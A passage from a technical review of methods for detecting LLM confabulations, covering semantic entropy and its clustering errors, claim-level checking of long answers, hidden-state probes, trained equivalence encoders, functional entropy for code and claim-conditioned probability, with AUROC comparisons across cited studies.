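The AUROC counts every wrong answer as an error, including wrong answers the model gives consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. However, 0.790 is the relevant figure for a monitor meant to catch all kinds of mistakes.

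The advantage over naive entropy also depends on how much room the answers leave for rewording. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, reran the comparison on the same five question sets but asked for answers "as briefly as possible". These are the AUROCs for two of their four models:

| Question set | Falcon 7B, naive | Falcon 7B, semantic | Llama 2 7B, naive | Llama 2 7B, semantic |
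|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.751 | 0.784 |
| SQuAD | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.757 | 0.785 |
| NQ-Open | 0.671 | 0.716 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| SVAMP | 0.732 | 0.698 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| BioASQ | 0.655 | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.852 |

The average gap is 0.04, less than half of the 0.10 in the *Nature* experiment, and naive entropy did better than semantic entropy for Falcon on SVAMP. Most of the gaps are about as large as the reported standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. Small gaps would be expected if semantic entropy works by removing differences in wording, since one-word answers have few of them. The discrete version of semantic entropy averaged within 0.003 of the standard version for both models.

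Raveendran and colleagues also tried clustering without an entailment model. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and grouped nearby vectors. This variant had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set. However, they used labelled answers to tune its two thresholds separately for each combination, and they did not do this for semantic entropy. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a monitor can work without an entailment model than that vectors work better.

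### Why biographies become questions

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single claim. Two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace, disagree on the profession and otherwise cover different events, so it makes little sense to ask whether they mean the same thing.

Resampling one sentence at a time does not separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about which fact to mention next. Farquhar and colleagues found that when a model rewrites the next sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family on one run and profession on another. These sentences differ in meaning, so they are put in separate clusters even if the model knows all of the facts.

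The researchers' solution was to turn each claim into questions, which fix the subject while leaving the answer open. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, then split the text automatically into 150 claims. Checking by hand, they found 45 of the claims to be wrong. For each claim, the procedure then ran as follows:

1. A language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, without giving the answer away.
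2. GPT-4 answered each question three times in as few words as possible, with the preceding text of the biography in view.
3. The researchers computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim. If more than half of the answers were refusals such as "unknown", they set the score to its maximum.
4. They averaged the result over the six questions.

This score had a higher AUROC than an adapted version of P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The test was small, with only 21 people and 45 errors. The main source of mistakes was the first step, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

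Semantic entropy can also give a contradicted claim the same score as a mostly confirmed one, because it measures how much the answers disagree, not whether they support the claim. Suppose a biography names Lyon as a birthplace and all three new answers name Paris. Counting the original claim, the clusters hold three answers and one, for an entropy of 0.56 nats. If two of the new answers had named Lyon and one Paris, the clusters would again hold three and one, and the entropy would be the same.

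### Long answers in 2026

More recent work has confirmed that scoring a long answer as one unit is unreliable. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGSC* that a prompt such as "Tell me about Einstein" may produce one answer about physics and another about family life. On LongFact, a set of prompts covering 38 topics, they found almost no correlation (−0.067) between semantic entropy and the factual accuracy of Llama 3 70B's answers. A good uncertainty score would have a strongly negative correlation.

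Most newer methods therefore score single sentences or claims, but many of them skip the questions. They check directly how many of the resampled answers support a claim. For a claim $s$ and resampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$\text{support}(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \text{ entails } s),$$

with the probabilities coming from an entailment model. This measure does distinguish a contradicted claim from a confirmed one.

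In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared direct checking with question-based scoring on biographies and on texts about science and geography, using five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Direct checking had AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.794. The best question-based score had AUROCs between 0.555 and 0.654, at least 0.08 lower than direct checking for every model and dataset.

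Bouchard and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the size of the claims. They split text into the smallest possible facts, such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has several right answers, because Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so disagreement among the answers is not evidence of an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one right answer, but the wording suggests it. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, which make better questions, so the comparison does not show that their original procedure would have done as badly.

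Direct checking also takes far fewer model calls: for an answer with 25 claims, checking against ten resampled answers needed 11 extra calls, while the question-based method in this comparison needed 176. Five resampled answers worked nearly as well as ten. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less-supported half of the claims from biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

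The computing time for entailment checks depends on how finely a method splits the text. Luo and colleagues split a sentence only when the resampled answers lean towards supporting or contradicting it without clearly doing either, and they skip sentences that seem irrelevant. This cut computing time by about 60% compared with splitting every sentence. On Llama 3 70B's LongFact answers, their score had a weak rank correlation with accuracy (−0.229).

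Direct checking can fail when an early mistake shapes the rest of the answer. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a life story to match. Its resampled biographies resemble one another, so they support the false claims. When asked about the profession in a separate session, the model gives inconsistent answers.

Fan and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches. They measure how many resampled texts support each claim, then have the model answer up to three short questions about it. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues, they withhold the earlier text, so an invented career cannot influence the answers. The model then estimates how much the answers contradict what it wrote. Contradictions lower the confidence in that claim and, to a lesser degree, in the claims after it.

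Averaged over six models, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for direct checking alone and 0.841 for a method that maps which claims appear in which resampled texts. On LongFact, the combined score had 0.740 and direct checking 0.723. Questions seem to add a little to direct checking, though they are a poor substitute for it. For GPT-4o's biographies, the questions gave no advantage over the mapping method. They also required about 126 short answers for every long text by GPT-4o, and the whole procedure used 47% more tokens than the mapping method.

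### Predicting the score in one pass

Resampling takes a lot of compute even for short answers. OATML considers about five samples enough and estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single answer, including the comparisons. That may be acceptable for a medical question, but less so for every message a chatbot sends.

One alternative is to train the model to report its own doubt. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a model to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each claim in a long answer. Another alternative is to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) did this in *Semantic Entropy Probes* with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers.

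To train the probe, the researchers ran the full procedure once on a set of questions, with ten samples each, and labelled each question's semantic entropy as high or low. The probe then learned to predict the label from the hidden state at a single token. Training needs no reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation, because it reads only that one hidden state.

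Probes predicted the labels with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. They worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, so a system could decline to answer before generating anything. For sentence-length answers, probes on the network's middle layers often performed best. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly predict the next token, which often depends on grammar or word choice rather than on how certain the answer is.

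In one test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer along with each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it was trained without such passages.

Probes trained to predict semantic entropy detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the question sets resembled their training data. On unfamiliar question sets, they did better by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, depending on the model and answer length. They still performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same method to AI agents, using discrete semantic entropy to label hidden states recorded after a model has read web-search results.

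A probe could also score well by recognising the type of question rather than the model's uncertainty. On BioASQ, probes for Llama 2 7B had very high AUROCs even in the earliest layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings and so tend to have low semantic entropy. Probes also need access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot use them on models that return only text.

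## What goes wrong when answers are grouped by meaning?

Semantic entropy removes differences in wording only when the monitor correctly identifies which answers mean the same thing. In their *Nature* experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that the clustering separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", even though the two answers agree for a user who asked for the year. The pair fails the two-way entailment test because the full date entails the year but not the reverse.

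A splitting error like this makes the entropy depend on wording again. Suppose a model is certain of the year, and five of its ten answers give only the year while the other five give the full date. Splitting them into two equal clusters gives a semantic entropy of $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. A model that answers a different question with Paris eight times and Lyon twice has an entropy of only 0.500 nats. A monitor with a threshold of 0.6 would flag the certain model but not the undecided one.

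A merging error puts answers with different meanings into one cluster, which hides real uncertainty. If the entailment model treated Paris and Lyon as equivalent, the undecided model's score would fall from 0.500 to zero.

The chain rule gives the size of the damage. When a cluster that holds a share $P$ of the answers splits into fractions $a$ and $1-a$, the score rises by

$$P\,\big[-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)\big] \;\le\; P\log 2 .$$

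Splitting a cluster of two of the ten answers in two adds at most 0.14 nats to the entropy, while splitting a cluster of all ten can add up to 0.69. Splitting errors therefore do the most harm when the model gives the same answer every time, which is when a low score matters most for avoiding false alarms.

### Extra detail, numbers and dates

Grouping two answers whenever either one entails the other would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" together, but it would also let a vague answer bring contradictory ones into the same group. For example, "She was born in Lyon" and "She was born in Marseille" both entail "She was born in France".

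*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a date rule that treats a missing month or day as a match for anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. The usual clustering shortcut compares each new answer with one member of each cluster, which makes the score depend on the order of the samples. If "2000" comes first, both full dates join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If "1 January 2000" comes first, "2000" joins its cluster, "2 February 2000" starts a second one, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Chejarla's method avoids this problem by comparing every other answer with one fixed answer. None of the paper's experiments used dates, so the date rule is untested.

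Numbers and dates also cause grouping errors. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, note that standard entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty" and struggle with different date formats. The models also tend to treat nearby dates, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988", as the same. Lamb and colleagues therefore convert number words to digits and put dates into a standard year-month-day form.

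When a reference answer gives only a year, they also accept any date within that year as correct. A monitor in everyday use has no reference answer, so it would have to work out from the question how precise an answer needs to be.

A monitor can also extract a short answer from each sample and compare only those answers, ignoring the surrounding text. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cluster extracted answers this way in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* to study when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their score detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. Each of those problems has a single number as its answer, which is easy to extract, but an explanation of why something happened contains no such short answer.

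### The operator and the aggregator

Hoche and colleagues divide methods that compare sampled answers into two parts. An operator $s$ compares two answers to the question $x$, and an aggregator $F$ turns all the comparisons into one uncertainty score:

$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S).$$

In semantic entropy, the operator is the two-way entailment test and the aggregator is the entropy over the resulting clusters. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have focused mostly on aggregators and borrowed operators from models built for other tasks.

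They examined three borrowed operators. The first is an entailment model, and the second is a sentence encoder, which turns each answer into a vector and measures the cosine similarity between vectors. The third uses the language model's own hidden states at the final token of each answer.

To see how these operators fail, the researchers built pairs of answers whose relation they knew. For each question, they paired the shortest correct answer with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin." and a sentence that also gives the year *The Origin of Species* appeared. They also paired full sentences with the bare names in the answer key. To make contradictory pairs, they had a language model swap the key fact in a correct sentence, for example by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. They also searched for correct and incorrect answers that ended in the same four words. The last column of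 the table gives the scores from an encoder they trained for the purpose.

| Pair of answers | Same answer? | Borrowed operator | Its mean score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | Sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |
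| Key fact swapped | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Same last four words | No | Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |

On average, the sentence encoder gave contradictory sentences a cosine similarity of 0.91 and equivalent answers in different forms 0.36. Raising the monitor's threshold would not solve this problem, because any threshold low enough to group the typical equivalent pair would also group the typical contradictory pair.

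The entailment result of 0.29 comes from comparing the shortest and longest of 20 answers, but most answers to a question are closer in length. It shows how badly padding can disrupt the comparison, and the effect is probably smaller for the average pair.

### Keeping the similarity as a number

A monitor can soften such mistakes by not forcing each comparison into a yes or a no. Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, works as follows:

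1. Treat each answer as a point in a network, and give the link between two answers a weight $W_{ij}$ equal to their similarity. The original method uses the probabilities from an entailment model.
2. Compute the Laplacian $L = D - W$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the total weight of the links at each answer.
3. Compute the heat kernel $K = e^{-tL}$, which describes how heat would spread along the links in time $t$. Heat spreads readily between similar answers.
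4. Divide $K$ by the sum of its diagonal, so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and take their entropy, $-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$.

The entropy is low when the answers agree, because one eigenvalue dominates, and reaches its maximum when they are unrelated, because the eigenvalues are equal. Semantic entropy is the special case in which the kernel consists of separate blocks, one for each cluster.

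A simpler graded method takes the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix without building a network. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues after rescaling are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If "1998" and "1 October 1998" have a similarity of 0.5, the score is 0.56 nats. Hard clustering could only give 0 or 0.69 nats.

Graded methods still depend on the operator's similarity scores. If two contradictory answers were given a similarity of 0.91, they would score just 0.18 nats under the simpler method. The opposite error, in which equivalent answers look uncertain, can be just as severe. If 20 answers are all equivalent but the entailment model gives every pair a similarity of 0.29, kernel language entropy is 2.81 nats with $t = 0.3$, the setting Hoche and colleagues used. That is close to the maximum of $\log 20 = 3.00$. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80 instead, the entropy would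 be 0.79 nats.

### Training an encoder on factual equivalence

Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder to give similar vectors to answers that state the same fact in response to a question. They built the training pairs without asking anyone to compare two answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 3,160 questions ten times each, and a larger model checked every answer against the answer key. They then treated two correct answers to the same question as equivalent, even if the wording differed, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different.

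Of the 3,160 questions, 1,720 had at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer. From each of these, the researchers drew triplets consisting of a correct answer $a$, another correct answer $p$ and an incorrect answer $n$. Training reduces the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\big).$$

If the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.90 and the incorrect one has 0.85, the loss is 0.15, and training pushes the incorrect answer away. The loss reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.2. Because all three answers address the same question, topic and sentence structure do little to distinguish them, so the encoder must rely on the words that state the fact.

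The choice of incorrect answers used to train the encoder mattered. The graded method that uses eigenvalues directly had a mean AUROC of 0.679 with the untrained encoder and 0.759 with the trained one. When the incorrect answers came from unrelated questions, the AUROC was only 0.705. Training on correct pairs alone gave 0.650, worse than no training. Leaving the question out of the encoder's input had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC to 0.742.

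The researchers then put the encoder into existing methods and left the aggregators unchanged. They used six models, three of which answered questions about images, and tested each on three question sets. None of these models or question sets had played a part in the training. These are the mean AUROCs over the 18 combinations:

| Method | Original operator | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
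| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, sentence encoder | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The best version reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest original method. Across seven methods and 18 combinations, the encoder raised the AUROC in 120 of 126 cases. One of the seven methods is a token-level score that uses weights from the encoder and does not compare answers. The encoder is also faster because it processes each of the 20 answers once, whereas an entailment model processes pairs. The time spent on comparisons fell from over a second per question to about 0.03 seconds.

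Hoche and colleagues conclude that the operator is the limiting part of these methods. Their figures mostly support this, but the aggregator matters too, especially when the operator is poor. Moving from semantic entropy to kernel language entropy raised the mean AUROC by about 0.07 with entailment models and by 0.03 with the trained encoder. The smaller gap may be partly due to the cut-off for joining two answers, which they fixed at a similarity of 0.5. Raising it to 0.7 increased the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.724 to 0.751, nearly level with the graded methods. A monitor with a good operator and a well-chosen cut-off may therefore gain little from a more complex aggregator.

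Because the training treats all correct answers as equivalent, the encoder learns to ignore details that the question did not ask for, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check a whole sentence. It would probably place "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" and "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1869" close together. This works for a monitor that checks who wrote the book, but the monitor would miss the wrong year.

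### How much clustering errors matter

Other evidence suggests that ordinary clustering is good enough. In the hand-labelled samples from Kuhn and colleagues, the entailment model correctly judged whether answers were equivalent about 94% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues found that switching between available operators made little difference. Hoche and colleagues reply that none of those operators suited the task.

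Even with 94% accuracy per comparison, a monitor can often group answers incorrectly, because a single question requires many comparisons. When ten answers all agree, the monitor must make nine correct comparisons to put them in one cluster. If mistakes were independent, the chance would be $0.94^9 = 0.57$, and the other 43% of such questions would have at least one false split. Splitting off a single answer raises the score from zero to 0.33 nats. Real mistakes are probably not independent. They are likely to be concentrated in questions about dates and numbers, which would badly distort the scores for a few questions and leave most unaffected.

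Grouping very short answers by entailment can work less well than matching their text. Chejarla tested eight models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, with prompts that asked for the answer on its own line. The main experiments joined two answers only if they were identical apart from capitalization, punctuation and articles. When Chejarla also joined answers that a small entailment model classified as entailing each other, AUROC fell by 0.011 to 0.026 for every method that relies on agreement between answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy from five samples, with ties broken by the model's stated confidence, fell from 0.824 to 0.808.

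Chejarla audited 200 of the 9,812 answer pairs that the entailment model had merged. One rater judged 175 acceptable (such as "yale" and "yale university"), 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 clearly wrong merges joined distinct names from TriviaQA, including "kiwano" with "kiwi" and "bagpuss" with "casper".

The AUROC fell even though nearly nine in ten of the merges were acceptable. Identical answers already shared a cluster, so the new rule could only add merges between differently worded answers. When a model's short answer is correct, it is often the same string every time, which leaves little to merge. Most of the new merges may therefore have fallen on questions where the model's answers varied, lowering the scores of its errors more than those of its correct answers. This is a guess, because Chejarla did not trace the effect of individual merges. The entailment model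 was also smaller than those in most other studies, and a larger one might avoid many of the wrong merges.

The audit checked only pairs that the model had merged, so it could not detect equivalent answers that the model had left apart. A fuller audit would sample both merged and separated pairs and report the two error rates separately, because wrong splits and wrong merges move the score in opposite directions.

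The sampling temperature can matter about as much as the clustering method. Lamb and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 while keeping the clustering method fixed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy rose from 0.755 to 0.833 on TriviaQA, from 0.690 to 0.749 on Natural Questions and from 0.590 to 0.653 on SQuAD. Part of the gain may still come from the clustering, because a lower temperature produces fewer different wordings for the entailment model to split into separate clusters.

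Answer format probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Chejarla prompted for short answers, and Lamb and colleagues encouraged them with worked examples. Hoche and colleagues set no length limit and sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so the entailment model received a mixture of single names and padded sentences. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy then had a mean AUROC of 0.577, and for Phi-3.5-mini it was 0.458, worse than guessing. The trained encoder raised the mean to 0.840. On AdVQA, a set of questions about images, it raised semantic entropy's AUROC only from 0.637 to 0.666.

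Careful string matching may therefore be enough when a monitor can use bare answers in a fixed format. A better method for comparing answers could help much more when their lengths vary.

### Programs that do the same thing

Computer code makes the problem of equivalence sharper. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input, however different they look. Suppose a task asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, and a model writes three programs:

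| Program | Output for $n=1$ | Output for $n=4$ | Output for $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, $n(n+1)/2$ | 1 | 10 | 55 |
| Loop that adds the numbers up to $n$ | 1 | 10 | 55 |
| Loop that stops at $n-1$ | 0 | 6 | 45 |

The formula and the first loop look nothing alike but are equivalent. The two loops may differ by only a couple of characters, yet they give different results. Running all three programs on the same inputs groups them correctly if the inputs expose the difference. All three return 0 for $n=0$, so testing only that input would put them in the same group. In general, passing a finite set of tests cannot prove that two programs are equivalent, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs.

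Entailment models are trained on pairs of ordinary sentences and are poor at determining what code does. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Functional Entropy* on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL. Five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote one main solution and ten more samples per problem. The entailment model put nearly all the programs for a problem into one cluster, regardless of what they did, so semantic entropy was close to zero for both right and wrong solutions.

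The researchers replaced the entailment model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read pairs of programs without running them and judged whether they would produce the same outputs. They call the entropy over the resulting clusters functional entropy. The researchers did run code to decide which solutions were correct and to check Gemini's decisions.

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models. For comparison, the last column shows the best simple score from a single solution, the highest token entropy in the program.

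| Language | Entailment clusters | Functional entropy | Highest token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.74 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 | 0.62–0.71 |

The 0.74 for Python came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and is an exception, since the other four models scored between 0.50 and 0.53. In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, the best score was functional entropy or one of two simpler scores from the same judge, the number of clusters and the number of samples that match the main solution. Their advantage over token entropy was clear in Python but small in Java, where token entropy did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

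Using a graded score instead of hard clusters helped here as well. Bouchard and colleagues used the same entailment model to average the probability that the main solution and each sample do not contradict each other. This score had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.71 in Python and 0.67 to 0.79 in SQL, so the probabilities contained useful information that was lost in hard clustering. In SQL, whose queries look somewhat like English sentences, the score did about as well as the judge's matches with the main solution.

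Checks against actual outputs showed that the judge separated equivalent programs far more often than it grouped different ones together. When it judged two programs equivalent, it was right 93% to 97% of the time. However, it wrongly separated 10% to 18% of Python solutions from programs that behave the same way, and perhaps as many as 45% of SQL queries. Bouchard and colleagues describe the resulting rise in entropy as conservative and found that it did not reduce the AUROC. That is possible if entropy rises by similar amounts for right and wrong solutions. But the higher entropy would cause a monitor with a fixed threshold to raise more false alarms on correct code, and the threshold would need to be set separately for each language.

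The scores were fairly stable in other respects. When the samples were shuffled, the AUROC usually varied over a range of 2 to 4 points. Replacing the judge with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02, while GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.07. Five samples did almost as well as ten and required at most 15 comparisons per problem.

Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the code to asking a judge when a monitor can run it safely and has good tests. Often the monitor can't run it, because the program needs a private database or a service that is unavailable during the check. Tests written by a language model are a partial substitute, but they may miss the same cases as the program, in which case every sample passes.

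## Can synonyms be merged at a single token?

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) needs only one sampled answer, unlike semantic entropy, because it looks for synonyms among the words that were likely at each position. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) introduced CCP to find false claims in long texts, where a new sample may never mention the claim that needs checking.

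### Three kinds of uncertainty at one word

Suppose a model has written "She studied" in a biography and goes on with "painting". These were the probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "painting" |
|---|---|---|
| "painting" | 0.40 | The word the model wrote |
| "art" | 0.25 | Another wording |
| "sculpture" | 0.10 | A different field of study |
| "acting" | 0.05 | A different field of study |
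| "abroad" and similar words | 0.20 | A different kind of claim |

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in such a distribution:

- Claim-type uncertainty concerns which claim comes next, such as what she studied or where.
- Surface-form uncertainty concerns the wording, such as "painting" or "art".
- Claim uncertainty concerns what the claim says, such as painting, sculpture or acting.

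Only claim uncertainty bears on whether the text is true. A biography is equally accurate whether it gives the place of study or the field first, and whichever synonym it uses. But a model that splits its probability between "painting" and "sculpture" may not know what the person studied.

### Deriving the ratio

Choosing a word amounts to choosing a claim type $T$, then a meaning $M$ of that type, then a word $w$ with that meaning. If each meaning belongs to only one claim type, the word's probability is a product of three factors:

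$$P(w) = P(T)\times P(M \mid T)\times P(w \mid M).$$

In the example this is $0.80 \times 0.81 \times 0.62 \approx 0.40$. The logarithms of these factors add, as in the chain rule for entropy. The surprisal of "painting" is 0.92 nats, of which 0.22 come from the claim type, 0.21 from the claim itself and 0.49 from the wording. A monitor that uses raw surprisal therefore measures mostly wording at this token.

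CCP keeps only the middle factor:

$$\text{CCP}(w) = P(M \mid T) = \frac{P(M)}{P(T)} = \frac{\sum_{v \in M} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in T} P(v)}.$$

The monitor has no list of meanings or claim types, so it uses an entailment model to sort the alternatives:

1. It takes the ten likeliest words at the position. If a word consists of several tokens, a beam search, which extends several likely continuations in parallel, completes it.
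2. It substitutes each alternative for the written word and leaves out the rest of the text.
3. The entailment model compares each altered text with the original. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same meaning. One that contradicts it counts as a different meaning of the same claim type. A neutral one counts as another claim type.
4. The monitor adds the probabilities of the written word and the entailing alternatives, then divides by that sum plus the probabilities of the contradicting alternatives. Neutral alternatives enter neither part of the ratio.

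If the entailment model accepts "art" as equivalent, the result is

$$\text{CCP}(\text{painting}) = \frac{0.40 + 0.25}{0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05} = \frac{0.65}{0.80} \approx 0.81,$$

about twice the raw probability of 0.40.

Function words such as "the" and "of" automatically get a score of 1. The monitor then multiplies the word scores over a claim $C$ and subtracts the product from 1:

$$U(C) = 1 - \prod_{w \in C} \text{CCP}(w).$$

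If the claim's two other content words score 0.95 each, its uncertainty is $1 - 0.81 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.27$. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that a single word whose likely alternatives contradict it can pull the product towards zero. This property is useful for detecting factual errors, which often involve only one date or name.

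### Biographies in four languages

Fadeeva and colleagues had seven models write biographies, mostly of famous people, in English, Chinese, Arabic or Russian. GPT-4 split the texts into single claims, and a language model matched each claim to the words that expressed it. This matching failed for about 5% of Vicuna 13B's claims. FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, labelled the English claims, and people labelled the rest.

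The researchers compared CCP with the plain probability of a claim's words, perplexity, the highest token entropy in the claim, and P(True), which here asks the model whether the claim is true. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and language | CCP | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.66 | 0.60 (token entropy) |
| Vicuna 13B, English | 0.66 | 0.61 (P(True)) |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.71 | 0.64 (plain probability) |
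| GPT-3.5, English | 0.58 | 0.54 (plain probability) |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.63 (P(True)) |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.61 (token entropy and P(True)) |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 (plain probability) |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 (plain probability) |

CCP scores highest in every row, usually by 0.04 to 0.07. Its leads of 0.01 for Yi and GPT-4 are smaller than the reported margins of error, and the GPT-4 result depends on about 15 false claims out of 200. Precision was also low. On Vicuna's claims, CCP reached an AUPRC of 0.24, compared with about 0.22 for random scores, because FactScore found 22% of those claims unsupported.

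The human evaluation was more favourable to CCP. Annotators checked 100 of Vicuna's English claims. Against their labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for token entropy and 0.72 for FactScore. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that a model's own probabilities can compete with a tool that consults an outside source. A sample of 100 claims is weak evidence for this. The comparison also favours CCP because FactScore gives only yes-or-no answers, while AUROC rewards graded scores.

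The researchers then varied parts of the method on Vicuna's biographies. An entailment model with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million. Replacing the product with a mean, a minimum or a length-normalised product lowered the AUROC by 0.01 or 0.02. Using five alternatives instead of ten lowered it by 0.02, and using more than eight did not improve it.

### Comparisons by other researchers

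CCP has remained modestly ahead of plain token scores in most later tests. It did best on the *MUCH* claims of Dentan and colleagues, with an AUROC 0.035 higher than token entropy's. At a threshold where 80% of its flags were right, it caught 23.5% of the wrong claims. On HalluEntity, CCP's AUROC was no better than entropy's.

The clearest evidence for short answers comes from *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), which tests CCP alongside 13 other existing methods and a new one that merges synonyms without an entailment model. The new method sorts the model's vocabulary into 16,000 clusters in advance, using the model's token embeddings. One cluster contains "TV" and "television", another "trash", "junk" and "garbage". At each position, the monitor adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the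 written token's cluster. It also adds the probabilities of tokens that begin the text the model went on to write, so "tele" counts towards "television".

The table shows AUROCs averaged over six models. Answer probability is the product of the token probabilities with no merging. Semantic entropy uses five extra samples per question.

| Question set | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | CCP | Token clustering |
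|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.753 | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.883 | 0.889 |
| WebQuestions | 0.718 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Merging synonyms improves on plain probability by one to four points. Token clustering lacks CCP's denominator, so in the "painting" example it would give 0.65 where CCP gives 0.81. It still does slightly better than CCP, which suggests that correcting for claim type matters little when the question already fixes the type of claim in the answer. The correction may matter more in a biography, but Cao and colleagues tested only short answers.

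The fixed clusters have a weakness too, because they ignore context. Cao and colleagues warn that a word with two senses can bring unrelated words into one cluster, although the model usually gives very low probability to the words that don't fit. They exclude numerals from the clustering because numerals with similar vectors may not be equal.

Resampling has done better than CCP on longer outputs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the CCP paper, rated methods by the rejection score that Goloburda and colleagues also used, in which 1 is perfect. On outputs of more than 210 characters, the best resampling method scored 0.64, CCP 0.36 and plain probability 0.26. On outputs of one or two characters, plain probability scored 0.71 and CCP 0.59.

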